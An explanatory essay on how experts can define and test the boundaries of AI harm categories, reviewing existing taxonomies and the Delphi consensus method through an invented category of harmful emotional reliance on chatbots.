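# Building expert consensus on what an AI harm category should cover

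## What are experts agreeing on when they define a harm category?

An AI harm taxonomy sorts the ways AI systems can hurt people into categories. Each category has a name and a definition that determines which cases belong in it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, sorts incidents into 13 categories. Ten derive from an older taxonomy, and the tracker's makers added the other three, including psychological harm, so even the list of categories reflects someone's decision about what to include.

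Experts can agree on the name of a harm category and still disagree about what it covers. Two people may both want "psychological harm" on the list, for example, but disagree about whether it includes a user sleeping badly for a week after a chatbot insulted him. This is a boundary case, a concrete case where reasonable readers may disagree about whether a definition applies. Almost any wording will handle the clear cases, so most of the effort of writing a definition goes into the boundary cases.

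Many of the people who depend on these definitions had no hand in writing them, and most cannot ask the drafters what they meant. Benchmark makers, who build standard tests for AI models, need a definition to decide which outputs a test should count. People who label data apply it to one text or one incident at a time. For the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm or came close to it, two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, classify each incident independently, and reviewers then check their work. Official bodies also need shared terms. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines "AI incident" and "AI hazard" as groundwork for a common reporting framework among governments. According to CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*, regulators have to understand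 the different types of harm before they can decide how to regulate them. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is meant for campaigners, teachers, product teams and the general public as well as policymakers.

### An invented category

Suppose that a group is drafting a taxonomy and wants a category called "harmful emotional reliance on a chatbot". The category, the draft and the panel are all invented. The first draft of the definition reads "emotional dependence on a chatbot that harms the user", which sounds sensible and decides almost nothing. The organisers of the exercise, the steering group, therefore ask a panel of experts to agree or disagree with three statements:

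- (A) The category covers a user who drops friends and family for the chatbot.
- (B) The category covers a user who is in lasting distress after the company changes the chatbot.
- (C) The category covers very long daily use without distress or other loss.

The user in statement A may be content, so an expert who agrees with A accepts that losing one's friends is a harm whether or not the person minds. The user in statement B is clearly distressed, but an expert might blame the company's decision or see the distress as ordinary grief. Statement C describes only hours of use, with no distress or loss. An expert who agrees with C either thinks that such reliance is a harm in itself or is mistakenly answering whether heavy use tends to lead to harm later.

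### Four questions that look like one

That mistake is easy to make because people ask at least four questions about a harm category, often at once: what the category covers, whether a given case falls in it, how severe the harm is, and how likely it is.

Suppose a retired man talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and has stopped answering his daughter's calls. Coverage is the question of whether withdrawal from one's family belongs under "harmful emotional reliance", and the answer is the same for everyone. Whether he withdrew because of the chatbot or because he and his daughter had quarrelled is a question about his case. Severity is how badly the withdrawal has damaged his life, and likelihood is the share of users who will withdraw in the same way. Two experts can agree on coverage and still classify him differently because they read the facts of his life differently. They can also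 disagree on coverage and both leave him out, one because he quarrelled with his daughter first and the other because she thinks lost contact is never a harm of this kind.

Existing instruments separate these questions to varying degrees. The guide that CSET's annotators use for the AI Incident Database divides the judgement into small items. For one item, annotators record only whether tangible harm occurred, disregarding for the moment whether an AI was involved and whether anyone can identify who suffered. CSET's framework defines tangible harm as observable, verifiable and definitive. It also counts potential harm as AI harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) explains that the framework records harm that occurred separately from harm that may occur, so that users of the data can study either.

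The MIT tracker rates severity in each harm category on five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the lowest score doesn't distinguish incidents outside the category from those inside it that did little damage. This doesn't affect counts of catastrophes, but it makes the scores much less useful for finding where a category's boundary lies.

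A panel can confuse the questions in the same way. An expert who believes that lasting distress after a chatbot changes is real but very rare might vote against statement B, and the steering group would then count a view about likelihood as a view about coverage. When a panel is testing a definition, the statements need to be worded so that experts answer only the coverage question.

### From a loose idea to a measuring instrument

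Social scientists were trying to measure vague but important concepts, such as democracy and ideology, long before AI researchers faced the same problem. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts for generative AI a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in political science in 2001. The framework has four levels. The first, the background concept, is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The second, the systematized concept, is one explicit formulation chosen from that range. The third consists of measurement instruments, which are the procedures and artifacts that produce data, such as labelling guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. The fourth consists of the measurements themselves.

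Wallach and colleagues' running example is text that demeans social groups. The concept initially covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". The researcher narrows it, first by choosing groups (say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then by adopting a definition based on dehumanizing or offensive associations. Wallach and colleagues regard such a definition as still too loose, because it does not connect the idea to anything a reader could find in a text. The researcher therefore names patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or to a disease, and decides to combine them by counting each pattern in an output and summing the counts. Work on the measurement instruments starts only after this, and involves choosing annotators, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilot studies to find out where the guidelines confuse people. Cost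 and feasibility often force the researcher to go back and change the concept.

For the invented category, the background concept is everything people mean when they worry about someone relying too much on a chatbot. The one-line draft starts to define the systematized concept, and the panel's answers on A, B and C would define it further by settling which observable things (withdrawal from friends, distress, hours of use) count towards the category. An instrument might be a questionnaire for users or a guide for labelling chat logs.

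Developers of AI benchmarks often jump from the first level to the third. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype in general terms and then move almost directly to test items, so crowdworkers rely on their own reading of the definition. One worker may count a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype while another does not, and readers cannot tell from the resulting score which view it reflects.

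Expert review can enter this sequence at two points. Experts can compare the written definition with the background concept and ask whether it captures the right thing, which Wallach and colleagues call a conceptual debate. Or they can compare the instrument with the definition and ask whether the guidelines and scoring rules apply it faithfully, which is an operational debate. The two debates call for different people. Few people outside machine learning can evaluate a classifier, but a clinical psychologist, or someone who has had long-running problems with a chatbot, can judge statement A without seeing one. Wallach and colleagues count this as a main advantage of writing the definition down as a separate step, because policymakers, users and members of affected groups can argue about it before it is turned into code. The panel in the invented example enters at the first point.

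Such a panel often argues about values. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, examined the long dispute over mathematical definitions of fairness and concluded that much of it came from different understandings of what fairness is, rather than from mathematics. The formulas hid this difference from the people whom the systems would affect. Jacobs and Wallach want such disputes to take place openly, as disputes about values. Statement C is open to the same confusion. A steering group could treat it as a technical question about the right threshold, such as four or six hours a day, and the panel might settle on a number without anyone explaining why contented use should count as a harm.

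### Leaving out what belongs, letting in what does not

At this stage, experts judge a definition by its content validity, the degree to which the parts of a definition or measure cover the intended concept. A definition can fall short by leaving out something that belongs or by including something that does not. Jacobs and Wallach address both problems by asking that a measure draw on "those—and only those" properties that relate to the concept.

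Both failures can occur at once, as they show with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which excludes crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of people who did nothing. In the chatbot example, a definition that required distress would exclude the contented user of statement A, while one based on hours of use would include everyone described by statement C. Whether either result is a mistake depends on what the category is meant to capture, so the panel has to settle the intended concept before it can find fault with the wording.

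Medicine has the most developed rules for this kind of check. *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) sets standards for questionnaires in which patients report on their own health. The standards cover relevance (every item belongs), comprehensiveness (nothing important is missing) and comprehensibility (patients understand the items as the developers intended). In one example, a fatigue questionnaire contains the item "I have energy", which may measure either fatigue from its opposite end or vitality, a related concept. Omissions are no easier to judge, because what patients name when asked what is missing, as they usually will, may be a variation on an existing item or part of another concept.

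Terwee and colleagues also warn that one can measure an incomplete or incorrect concept very reliably. Similarly, AI labellers might apply a definition of emotional reliance with perfect consistency even though it misses half of what worried people in the first place. The parallel with medicine is limited, though, because a questionnaire adds up many items, so one irrelevant item only dilutes the score. A definition usually works as a pass-or-fail test, so one misplaced clause can misclassify a whole group of users. Indices from psychology and nursing, such as the content validity ratio, which turns experts' votes on single items into a number, were developed for items rather than for the clauses of a definition.

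Content validity also has to be assessed against a concept, and people may not share one. Jacobs and Wallach report that some schools of measurement require a single agreed understanding of the concept before anyone assesses content validity, while others require only a plain statement of which understanding the measure uses. They prefer the second approach as more practical, because researchers need to measure contested concepts too. A panel that follows it can agree that, for a taxonomy with a stated purpose, the emotional reliance category should cover A and B but not C, without having to decide what emotional reliance really is.

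### The Delphi study

Researchers usually put such statements to experts in a Delphi study. This is a survey of two or more rounds, normally anonymous, in which each expert sees a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The summary, called controlled feedback, can include reasons as well as ratings. A panellist who rejected statement B might read that a colleague has treated people in exactly that state, and then change her vote or keep it. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that advised the Air Force during the Cold War. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes a RAND study of November 1951 that asked seven experts by questionnaire how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates the addition of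 repeated rounds with feedback to Dalkey's work with Olaf Helmer in 1953, and *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) brought the procedure into the academic literature. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) recounts its spread far beyond military forecasting. Terwee and colleagues used it to settle their standards for content validity, with 159 experts over four rounds.

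The number of bombs has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. Dalkey's 1968 experiments also used questions with right answers. He asked students for figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, so he could check the group's median against the true value. More often than not, feedback brought the median closer to the true value. The scope of "harmful emotional reliance" has no true value to check against. Dalkey noted that his experiments covered only factual judgements, and he called the validity of the method "much more obscure" where value judgements are involved.

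Dalkey proposed three indirect tests of whether a value judgement has some substance. The answers should not scatter as though any answer would do, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. He added that there was some evidence of very little convergence when people state purely personal values. Statement C mixes factual and value judgements. A panel can be right or wrong about whether contented heavy users suffer later, but whether to call their present state a harm is a decision about what the taxonomy is for. If two similar panels reached opposite verdicts on C, they would fail Dalkey's third test, even if the members of each panel firmly agreed with one another.

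## How have the definitions in AI harm taxonomies been checked so far?

The makers of AI harm taxonomies have mostly checked them for gaps. They collect risks or incidents, try to sort all of them, and add a category when something doesn't fit. This works well for finding missing categories but poorly for finding badly defined ones, because someone who knows what the categories are meant to cover can usually place a case even when the definition is vague or two definitions apply.

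### Sorting what others have written

The largest exercise of this kind is MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which set out to merge the many existing classifications of AI risk into one. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 draws on 74 documents, from which the team extracted 1,725 risks, keeping to the original descriptions. The team first tried to code these risks using a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks with six areas. Some risks did not fit, such as failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities and competition between developers, so the team changed the categories and coded again, repeating this until the scheme could hold every relevant risk. The final scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains, each with a short definition, and accommodates 87% of the 1,725 risks. The rest were too thinly described to code or did not meet the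 team's definition of a risk.

Experts reviewed the list of sources for this work, but not the definitions. The team sent its preliminary list to the documents' authors and other experts and asked what was missing. Their suggestions supplied 9 of the first 43 documents. From May 2024 to December 2025, people recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. Asking for missing sources is a reasonable safeguard against leaving out a category that someone else has already described, but it doesn't show whether each category's boundaries are in the right place.

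Three authors coded the risks, with one reviewer for each risk, who discussed it with the team where that seemed relevant. The paper reports some agreement figures (two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 articles, for example), but they concern which articles to include rather than how risks were coded. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably with their taxonomy. The AI Incident Database nevertheless offers classifications that the researcher Simon Mylius generated automatically by applying the MIT scheme to its incidents.

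### Sorting incidents, and some stranger tests

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes HARM66+, a longer list of 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Khan and Prithula report that it covers every harm in more than 1,500 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, the public collection on which Abercrombie and colleagues based their taxonomy. They also tried it on 13 categories of social risk from a review of 1,781 documents, and on the harms in 16 major works of science fiction.

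The most original check of HARM66+ was whether removing any category would leave some morally important harm that the remaining ones could no longer express. All the categories passed. This is a sensible test for superfluous categories, but it can't establish that categories are mutually exclusive, which is one of the design aims of HARM66+, because two categories may each contain something unique and still overlap heavily. "Political oppression" appears among both harms to society and harms to individuals, and so does fraud. The user in statement A, who drops friends and family for a chatbot, could go under "loss of family and community bonds" or under social isolation. The table of 66 types gives names without definitions, so it has no wording that could decide between them.

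Khan and Prithula also report "strong consensus" on nine of the 11 categories, but this is consensus among ethical theories, not people. They scored whether each of 11 theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, would condemn a given harm directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions, or would be neutral. Strong consensus meant an average score of at least 2 and a p-value below 0.05. The published figures fit a scale of 3 for direct condemnation, 2 for indirect, 1 for conditional and 0 for neutrality, and a significance test that compares the average with zero. No theory received a neutral score on any category, so no category could fail that test. The paper names no outside raters, so the scores reflect the two authors' interpretations of the theories.

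*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes a check for gaps in its ten categories, which classify the AI risks that companies mention in their annual reports. The researchers had a language model label 100 of these mentions in its own words, without seeing the categories. The model classified 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers sorted these by hand into eight themes, none of which called for a new category. Four of the ten categories did not occur in the sample, and the paper acknowledges that the check leaves those four unvalidated. I also have a reservation about the sorting by hand, because deciding that two labels mean the same thing already involves drawing a boundary between categories.

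### Settling the wording by discussion

In a few projects, researchers examined the definitions themselves. Billiris, Gill and Bandara (2025), in *Privacy in the Age of AI*, drew 19 privacy risks from 45 studies and grouped them into four categories. They reviewed every definition with senior researchers in fortnightly sessions and adjusted the wording "through discussion and consensus". In describing this method, they don't report how many senior researchers attended, which definitions changed or whether anyone objected. They also describe the taxonomy there as "five-branch", although it has four categories. Without a record of the sessions, a reader can't tell whether the group dropped a branch or the number is a mistake.

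At least two categories still overlapped after the sessions. "Unauthorised data access" includes access by employees, and "malicious insider actions" includes staff who steal or misuse sensitive data. An employee who looks up a customer's file without permission and sells it fits both.

Abercrombie and colleagues worked with a larger and more open group. More than 25 volunteers answered a public call, met at least every two weeks from June 2023, and made decisions by "rough consensus", a practice from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under this practice, a group has to address each objection but doesn't have to satisfy every objector, and it doesn't settle questions by counting votes. The volunteers also showed a draft to outside experts in fields such as law, economics and human rights.

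They then tried the definitions on real cases. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, looked for incidents they disagreed on, and revised the definitions. Of these checks, this comes closest to testing boundary cases, because disagreement about an incident led the group to reconsider the wording. The group's software also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, for each incident. But the account of the rounds doesn't include the alpha values or list the definitions that caused disagreement.

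The people who tested the taxonomy had also drafted it, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tried it. Unlike people who have discussed a definition for months, a newcomer has only the text to show what it is supposed to mean. For example, the definition of psychological harm refers to the "mental health of an individual, organisation, or society", and a newcomer might well wonder what the mental health of an organisation is.

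Working groups also drafted the OECD's incident definitions and the hazard categories in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A group's agreed text shows which wording its members could accept, but not how close the decision was on any particular case, unless the group also publishes its disagreements.

CSET instead left part of the defining to users. Its framework requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. It supplies some common categories, such as financial loss and violation of privacy, and lets users add others. Users must specify the categories closely enough to apply them to a particular set of data. CSET did this for the AI Incident Database and documented its choices so that others can trace them and compare them with their own. Its summary of the framework does not describe a panel or vote. The documentation makes it easier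 to see what a definition includes, but each user still has to judge whether it includes the right things.

### Asking people who did not write the list

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) reports something closer to a test of content validity. A small panel of senior engineering managers said whether they recognised each of seven risk dimensions in their own teams, whether they could tell three risk profiles apart, and whether a set of scenarios resembled failures they had seen or found plausible. The paper counts any rating above 1 as recognition, and 90 of the 94 ratings met that threshold. It calls for a larger panel and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Recognition is also an easy standard to meet, because a manager can recognise a risk without knowing what it does and doesn't cover.

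*Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics* reports a Delphi study that tested a definition of AI itself. Researchers recruited participants at a 2024 medical informatics conference, asked them to comment freely on the European Commission's 2019 definition, and identified five themes in the first-round comments. The procedure could be used for a harm category, but published examples are hard to find, and there may be no AI harm taxonomy whose definitions have been tested with a Delphi study or the content validity ratio.

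### The Delphi study of 2026

One large Delphi study, however, used the definitions of an AI risk taxonomy. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79%) stayed through all three rounds. They rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Several of the repository's authors, including Saeri and Slattery, ran the study.

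Experts rated a risk only if they claimed relevant knowledge of it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was within five years. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with it. Every expert could also pick up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, whatever their speciality. The controlled feedback between rounds consisted of charts of the ratings, the experts' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

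The main results are about priorities. Assuming current practices continue, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming pragmatic measures are taken, their average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The experts considered users and the wider public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

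None of these questions was about the quality of the definitions. The experts read a definition of each risk and rated what it described. An expert who thought a definition left out something important could say so in a comment, but the ratings did not record the objection, and the definitions stayed the same in every round. Saeri and colleagues regard repeated rounds partly as a chance for experts who misunderstood a definition to correct their ratings. That makes sense when the aim is to rank risks, but in a study of the definitions themselves, the misunderstandings would be among the most useful results.

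### What counted as agreement

The study does publish far more about its ratings than the working groups did about their discussions. It has a consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility, it reports where experts failed to meet it, and the data are public. (For severity it reports the spread of the estimates and applies no such rule.)

The rule requires at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to lie exactly on it, so a clear majority must choose the same answer. The 90% requirement is weaker than it sounds on a five-point scale. If the median is 3, answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count as close, and only answers of 1 and 5 count against agreement.

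The paper is inconsistent about the second half. The methods section says more than 60%, a supplementary file says more than 50%, and the figure legends mention only the 90% condition. Three invented panels of 100 experts show how much this matters:

| Experts choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Within one point of the median | On the median | Legend (90% only) | Supplement (90% and over 50%) | Methods (90% and over 60%) |
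|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 45, 10, 45, 0 | 100% | 10% | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |
| 0, 20, 55, 20, 5 | 95% | 55% | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 0, 15, 70, 10, 5 | 95% | 70% | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |

Suppose the first panel had rated statement C, on heavy chatbot use by a contented user, with 2 for "disagree", 3 for "unsure" and 4 for "agree". Forty-five experts would want to exclude the case from the category and 45 would want to include it, but this would still count as consensus under the rule in the legends.

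The version of the rule also affects one of the study's findings. Saeri and colleagues report that experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. They may well be right, but the second half of the rule makes consensus easier to reach at the ends of the scale. When the median is 5, more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the 50% condition is met automatically. The median can be 3 even if hardly anyone chose 3, as in the first row of the table. Anyone could use the public data to calculate how much of the gap between 81% and 14% remains under each version.

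### What the ratings revealed about the definitions

The study was not designed to test definitions, but it revealed problems with several of them that a panel on definitions would want to know about. The clearest case is "AI welfare and rights", which the repository defines as ethical considerations about the treatment of potentially sentient AI, including discussions of their rights and welfare. Considerations and discussions are not harms, and the definition doesn't say who is harmed.

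The survey made this worse because its severity scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which included harm to an AI system, so experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights. The list of potentially vulnerable actors also left out AI systems. When assigning responsibility, some experts had harm to AI systems in mind and others had harm to humans. One commented that the category contains two separate questions: whether people will mistreat AI systems that can suffer, and whether people will make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. Another was almost certain that there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be enormous.

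Saeri and colleagues reported the AI welfare results in the supplement rather than in the main figures, and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant. This was the right decision, since an average of answers to different questions has no clear meaning. They could make it only because the experts had explained their ratings, which on their own would have made the category look like a minor risk.

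A different problem is that "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap. The first covers people using AI to develop or use weapons. The second covers AI systems whose abilities could cause mass harm, and its definition lists weapons development among those abilities and malicious people among the possible causes. A footnote in the paper gives a rule for separating them. A harm that requires a human to wield AI as a weapon belongs under weapons, and one that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. But according to the same footnote, an AI helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

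The definitions that the experts saw do not contain this rule, and at least one expert drew the line elsewhere. This expert cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence of severe harm from dangerous capabilities, but the footnote's rule would count them under weapons. The two categories also received almost the same results, with a mean severity of 3.49 for both and a 21.5% and 21.0% chance of catastrophe. This could be because the two risks are equally grave, or because some experts imagined the same events for both categories. In the second case, two of the top five places in the ranking partly reflect the same risk.

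In other comments, experts questioned whether a category belonged on the list. One did not regard lack of transparency as a meaningful risk to society in itself, because other categories already cover its consequences. Another called multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, more of a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. The organisers chose which comments to publish using criteria that included representativeness and clarity, so the published comments don't show how many experts held these views.

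The paper is inconsistent about whether the repository's categories overlap. Its supplement states that the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive, and that this mattered because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But its footnote on weapons says that the repository's coders put each risk in its most relevant category "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive". The footnote is consistent with Slattery and colleagues, who write that many risks span several domains.

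The confusion probably comes from how the repository counts risks. If a coder has to choose one category for each risk, no risk is counted twice, even when two definitions fit it. But the experts in the Delphi study estimated the harm from everything a definition covers, and they had no instruction to count bioweapons in only one of the two estimates.

Some wording has also changed since the experts gave their ratings. In the survey, the definition of weapons and cyberattacks ends with the use of weapons to cause mass harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the project's website, gives a shortened version that ends with using AI to "otherwise cause mass harm", which doesn't require a weapon. The website therefore shows the experts' ratings beside a broader definition than the one they rated.

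Breadth was a problem even where the wording stayed the same. Saeri and colleagues note that "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. An expert might consider one likely and the other unlikely, but could give only one set of estimates for both. The organisers accepted this because finer categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable. That is reasonable for a study of priorities, but a stable average may hide disagreement about what the category mainly consists of.

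The severity scale also had a gap. "Severe" financial loss ran from $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss started at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion had no place on the scale. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but a pilot with six experts showed that this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The organisers then raised the threshold without extending the severe level to meet it. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. A loss of that size falls into the gap if counted over one year but reaches the catastrophic level if counted over five.

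The scale may also have affected "overreliance and unsafe use", the repository category closest to the invented "harmful emotional reliance on a chatbot". Besides emotional reliance, it covers criminals exploiting users' trust and people relying on AI in medical emergencies. Its definition mentions weaker social ties, which fits statement A, but not distress after a company changes its product, as in statement B. Under this definition, emotional dependence is a bad outcome in itself, so the category might even cover some of the contented users in statement C.

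This category ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been reacting to vivid risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale did not cover part of what worried them. The scale itself gives some support to the second explanation, because psychological harm is not one of its ten areas. An expert who feared lasting distress among chatbot users would have had to express it as physical injury, financial loss or a violation of rights. One expert mentioned "LLM psychosis", an informal name for delusions linked to chatbot use, and filed it under false or misleading information.

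## How should a Delphi study of a definition be designed?

To test a definition, the steering group has to ask the panel where its boundaries lie, and concrete cases are the best way to do this. In *Medication administration errors from a nursing viewpoint*, Shawahna, Masri and colleagues (2016), working in Palestine, gave 50 experts a proposed definition of a medication administration error and 61 scenarios that might or might not count as one.

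When the panel accepted the definition in the second round, it had agreed on only 37 of the scenarios (36 were errors and one was not), and 24 were still open. A third round settled 16 of these, and the experts decided that the other eight depended on the clinical situation. Similarly, the 50 pharmacists in *Medication dispensing errors in Palestinian community pharmacy practice* (Shawahna, Haddad and colleagues, 2016) accepted a definition while 34 of their 83 scenarios were still open. If the researchers had asked only about the wording, they could have stopped after the second round and announced a consensus.

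A study of "harmful emotional reliance on a chatbot" could follow the same plan. Most of the evidence on how to run Delphi studies well comes from health research, where they are common. Some of it should carry over easily, since badly worded questions cause problems in any field. But members of a medical panel often share training and clinical experience, which psychologists, lawyers and engineers on an AI panel would not.

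### Collecting the cases

The steering group first collects elements that might belong in the definition, such as distress, withdrawal from other people and time spent, along with boundary cases to test them. It could search existing taxonomies and incident databases, and interview clinicians and people who have felt unable to stop using a chatbot. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, warn that a limited set of sources at this stage can bias the result. If all the cases came from news reports, for example, the panel would probably see many deaths and delusions but few lonely people who are content with their chatbot.

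In a classic Delphi study, the panel produces the statements in an open first round. Many researchers now start with statements drawn from the literature, one of several variations called "modified Delphi". Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found that 43% of 287 studies published between January 2018 and April 2021 reported a modified design. Prepared statements save the experts' time, but a panel can correct a bad statement more easily than it can notice a missing case. For *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, two co-chairs wrote all 11 starting statements, although the experts could point out missing elements.

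A steering group can also lose cases by keeping only those that many experts mention. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five Delphi studies about the needs of people with schizophrenia. Each study began with open questions, and a topic went forward to the vote only if at least 5% of the experts had named it. In the panel of 352 psychiatrists, this rule would have excluded a topic that 17 of them had raised.

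That is a reasonable way to shorten a list of common needs, but a study of a definition would lose some of its most useful material, because boundary cases are often unusual. If one clinician has treated a patient who was mourning a discontinued chatbot, the panel should vote on that case even if nobody else has seen one.

### Writing and piloting the statements

Each statement should make one claim, so that a vote against it has one meaning. Statement B, about a user in lasting distress after the company changes the chatbot, doesn't quite do this. The steering group could split it into one statement on whether the category covers grief for a chatbot and another on whether it covers harm that a company's decision sets off.

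Short statements also work better. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommended limit of 25 words. They also cite Markmann and colleagues, who found that experts have more difficulty judging long and abstract statements and give more moderate answers to them. On a definition, a moderate answer could mean that the case is borderline or that the expert had trouble following the sentence. Statements A, B and C have 12 to 16 words each.

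Some statements should describe cases the steering group expects the panel to reject. Without them, a panel could approve a definition so broad that it covers almost any heavy user. The study also has to count rejections as results. Many consensus rules measure only agreement, so statements with 10% and 50% support both fail. But if only 10% of the panel thinks statement C belongs in the category, the panel has agreed to exclude contented heavy use, whereas 50% support means it is divided. Shawahna, Masri and colleagues made this distinction by sorting their scenarios into errors, non-errors and equivocal cases.

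The steering group should then test the statements on a few people who resemble the future panellists, asking them to think aloud as they answer. Schifano and Niederberger describe answering a survey question as four steps: understanding the question, recalling what one knows, reaching a judgement and giving the answer. A vote records only the last step. For example, a psychologist might vote to include statement C and remark that a man who talks to a chatbot all day will be depressed within a year. Her remark shows that she has confused what the category should cover with how likely the harm is, which would not be clear from her vote alone.

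The choice of who pilots the survey matters, because people who helped to plan it already know what its statements are supposed to mean and are poorly placed to find the ones that others will misread. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Delphi study that produced a checklist for reporting consensus research. Two members of its steering committee piloted the survey, which led to editorial and formatting changes. Schifano and Niederberger recommend involving members of the relevant expert groups, to check whether the questionnaire is comprehensible, as well as specialists in method.

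### The open first round

In the first round, the experts should be able to add cases and object to the questions. Schifano and Niederberger found that 22% of the studies began with open questions only, while 66% combined closed questions with space for comments. Most of the others used closed questions alone, or at least mentioned no opportunity to comment. The ACCORD panel voted from the first round but could also propose new items, and it added seven to the steering committee's 41.

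For the chatbot category, the steering group could show the experts the draft definition and the cases collected so far, and ask which cases are missing, which are hard to decide and why. It then has to analyse the answers and turn them into statements. In 62% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, researchers did not report how they had analysed the open answers, or 68% excluding the 26 studies to which the question did not apply.

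Turning written answers into statements leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A therapist might write, "I have seen people grieve for a chatbot as they would for a partner." One organiser might record this as a reason to include lasting distress in the category, and another as a reason to leave it out, because we don't usually treat grief for a partner as a harm that the partner caused. Barrios and colleagues handled this step more carefully than most by having two trained health professionals independently match each answer to a category in an international classification, following established rules. No such classification exists for chatbot reliance, but two people can still code the answers separately, and the steering group can publish the comments beside the statements it drew from them.

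### Fixing the rules before the vote

Before anyone votes, the steering group should settle the answer scale, the consensus rule and the conditions for stopping. Otherwise it can choose the rule that gives the result it prefers. Suppose 40 experts use a five-point scale to rate a statement that the category covers a particular case. Eleven strongly agree, 18 agree, five neither agree nor disagree, and six disagree. If the group counts the top two answers, agreement is 72.5%, which passes a 70% threshold but fails a 75% one. If it also leaves out the five neutral experts, agreement is 83%, which passes both. If it counts only the experts who strongly agree, agreement is 27.5% of all 40.

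Many researchers used to run Delphi studies without defining consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The median threshold was 75%. Of the 100 studies, 86 concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those 86 had specified a threshold beforehand.

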